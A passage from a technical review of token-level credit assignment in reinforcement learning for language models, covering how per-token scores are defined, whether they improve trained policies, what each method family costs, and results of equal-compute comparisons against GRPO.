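$$\Delta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid s, a\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim q}\big[R \mid s, a'\big]$$

Here $q$ is the distribution that supplies the replacements $a'$. In the running example, if the policy supplies them, the second term is 0 and *Sydney* gets −2. If the replacement is always *Canberra*, *Sydney* gets −3. Each score is correct for its choice of $q$, so a benchmark has to fix $q$ and the policy that writes the continuations. Zhang also wants researchers to repeat identical continuations to measure the noise, and to report results at equal compute.

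### What the trained policy gains

Developers mostly care about the policy, but a better policy does not prove that credit assignment has improved, because the gain may come from extra data, a changed total reward or a lucky training run. Conversely, TCRM's more accurate scores did not lead to better answers in PPO. Its frozen version did, however, reach a comparable reward while drifting 26% less from the reference model.

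The cleanest experiments change only how credit is divided among tokens. Hu and colleagues shuffled DATC's weights among the tokens, and the entire gain disappeared. *Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval* (2026) reports another controlled comparison, for a model that finds a document by writing out its identifier. Both versions were trained with GRPO, and token-level rewards raised the share of queries for which the right document ranked first from 39.10% to 39.60% on one dataset and from 48.80% to 50.02% on another. These gains are small, even though the task is favourable because the correct identifier is known and a program can check each token against it.

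Token-level credit brought no measurable gain in the comparisons by Xu and colleagues and by Lafuente-Mercado, or in RLMEC's test on grade-school mathematics. Scores from contrasting explanations made GRPO much worse at competition problems. So far, token rewards have improved accuracy in some set-ups and made no difference or reduced it in others, and none of the accuracy tests reliably predicts when they will help.

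### What each family needs

The table leaves out what the developer already has for PPO or DPO. A "pass" means running a model over a finished response, which is much quicker than generating the response.

| Family | Labels needed | Additional models trained | Additional work per response | Still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human span or step labels | Marks on parts of responses | Usually one or more reward models | One pass per reward model | Annotators finding the errors, and labels that fit the current policy |
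| Labels from a stronger model | Edits or marks, often guided by preferences or correct solutions | Usually a token scorer | One pass, or a written critique | The stronger model's judgement |
| Token-level reward model | Whole-response preferences | One, which may replace the usual reward model | Usually none if it replaces that model | An assumption about how to divide the total |
| Division of an existing score | None | Usually none | From almost nothing (ABC, RED) to one backward pass (P2T, DATC) or many passes (SCAR) | A good reward model, and often access to its internals |
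| DPO's log-ratios | Whole-response preferences | None within DPO, otherwise a separate model | Up to two passes | DPO having put the credit in the right place |
| Contrasting prompts | None for the token scores | None | Two passes | Prompts that bring out the model's real mistakes |
| Sampled continuations | None for the steps | None, unless the results train a reward model | About 21,600 generated tokens for ten steps | A reliable score for every continuation |

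### The cost of 10,000 responses

Ten thousand responses of 600 tokens each contain 6 million tokens. The totals below are calculated from published figures, many of them for responses of other lengths, so they are useful only for comparing orders of magnitude.

Having one person mark errors in each response would cost about $16,500 at the rate Wu, Hu and colleagues paid. Marking errors would cost $1.4 million to $2.6 million at the per-token rate in the study by Dou and colleagues, who used ten workers per text and asked for explanations. Having ChatGPT revise the responses would cost about $12 at the 2023 price Guo and colleagues reported. The first and last figures would be higher for longer responses.

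Methods that only process the responses need no labels to assign credit. Computing DPO's log-ratios takes two passes per response, or 12 million response tokens in total, and DPO already does this work for the responses it trains on. T-REG's prompts contain each response twice, once as the answer to rewrite and once as the rewrite, so its two passes cover 24 million tokens, plus the questions and instructions. DATC adds 10,000 backward passes, which would take less than a tenth of the training time. SCAR would need far more computation, about 1.24 million reward model evaluations with ten segments per response in two groups of five.

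Sampling eight continuations after each of the first nine steps would generate 216 million tokens. In preference learning, the reward model would also have to score 720,000 continuations.

A developer can reuse a reward model trained on labels, but the methods that use passes or continuations need new ones for every response. For the 80,000 responses in Wu, Hu and colleagues' question-answering experiment, the continuations alone would total 1.7 billion tokens.

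### Results at equal compute

A developer could instead use the computation that token-level rewards require to train on more responses with ordinary rewards. Zhang calls it a fundamental question whether to use many crudely scored responses or fewer precisely scored ones, and found no paper up to July 2026 that answered it systematically.

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compares reward methods on problems with checkable answers, using 1,668 training runs on six models. It gives each method the same budget, measured both in generated tokens and in GPU-hours. One reward scored each step by sampling continuations from it. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this reward beat plain GRPO after the same number of updates, but it finished 14.3 percentage points behind at equal numbers of generated tokens and 7.8 points behind at equal training time. None of the four step-level rewards in the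 study beat GRPO on this model at equal training time.

The reversal makes sense given the token counts, because one policy can make many more updates while the other waits for continuations. Choosing better prompts was a more productive use of the budget. Training on problems the model had about an even chance of solving added 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 1.7 on Qwen3-0.6B.

This result is hard to reconcile with VinePPO, which matched PPO's best accuracy in less time despite having to generate continuations. One difference is that VinePPO was compared with PPO, which has to train a value model, while the new study used GRPO, which does not. The new study is preregistered and much larger, so it deserves more weight on whether continuations justify their extra computation compared with GRPO. It is weaker evidence about methods that only read the response, because they add so little computation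 that matching compute budgets would hardly change the result. Zhang also expects precise credit to justify its extra computation as responses get longer, and the study's two models, with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, are unlikely to produce very long responses.

### What laboratories report using

Published accounts from AI companies mostly describe coarse rewards. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with one score per response. According to Zhang, DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with GRPO and a reward for whether the final answer was correct. Nikulkov, who works at Meta, says the standard recipe uses a reward model that scores only the last token.

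Companies have also invested in finer feedback. OpenAI collected PRM800K, and Alibaba's Qwen team released the process reward models with the highest scores in the ProcessBench table. But a company can build such a model just to check or select solutions, as OpenAI did in the PRM800K study, without using it to train a policy. None of these accounts covers the training of the newest commercial models, which may be different.
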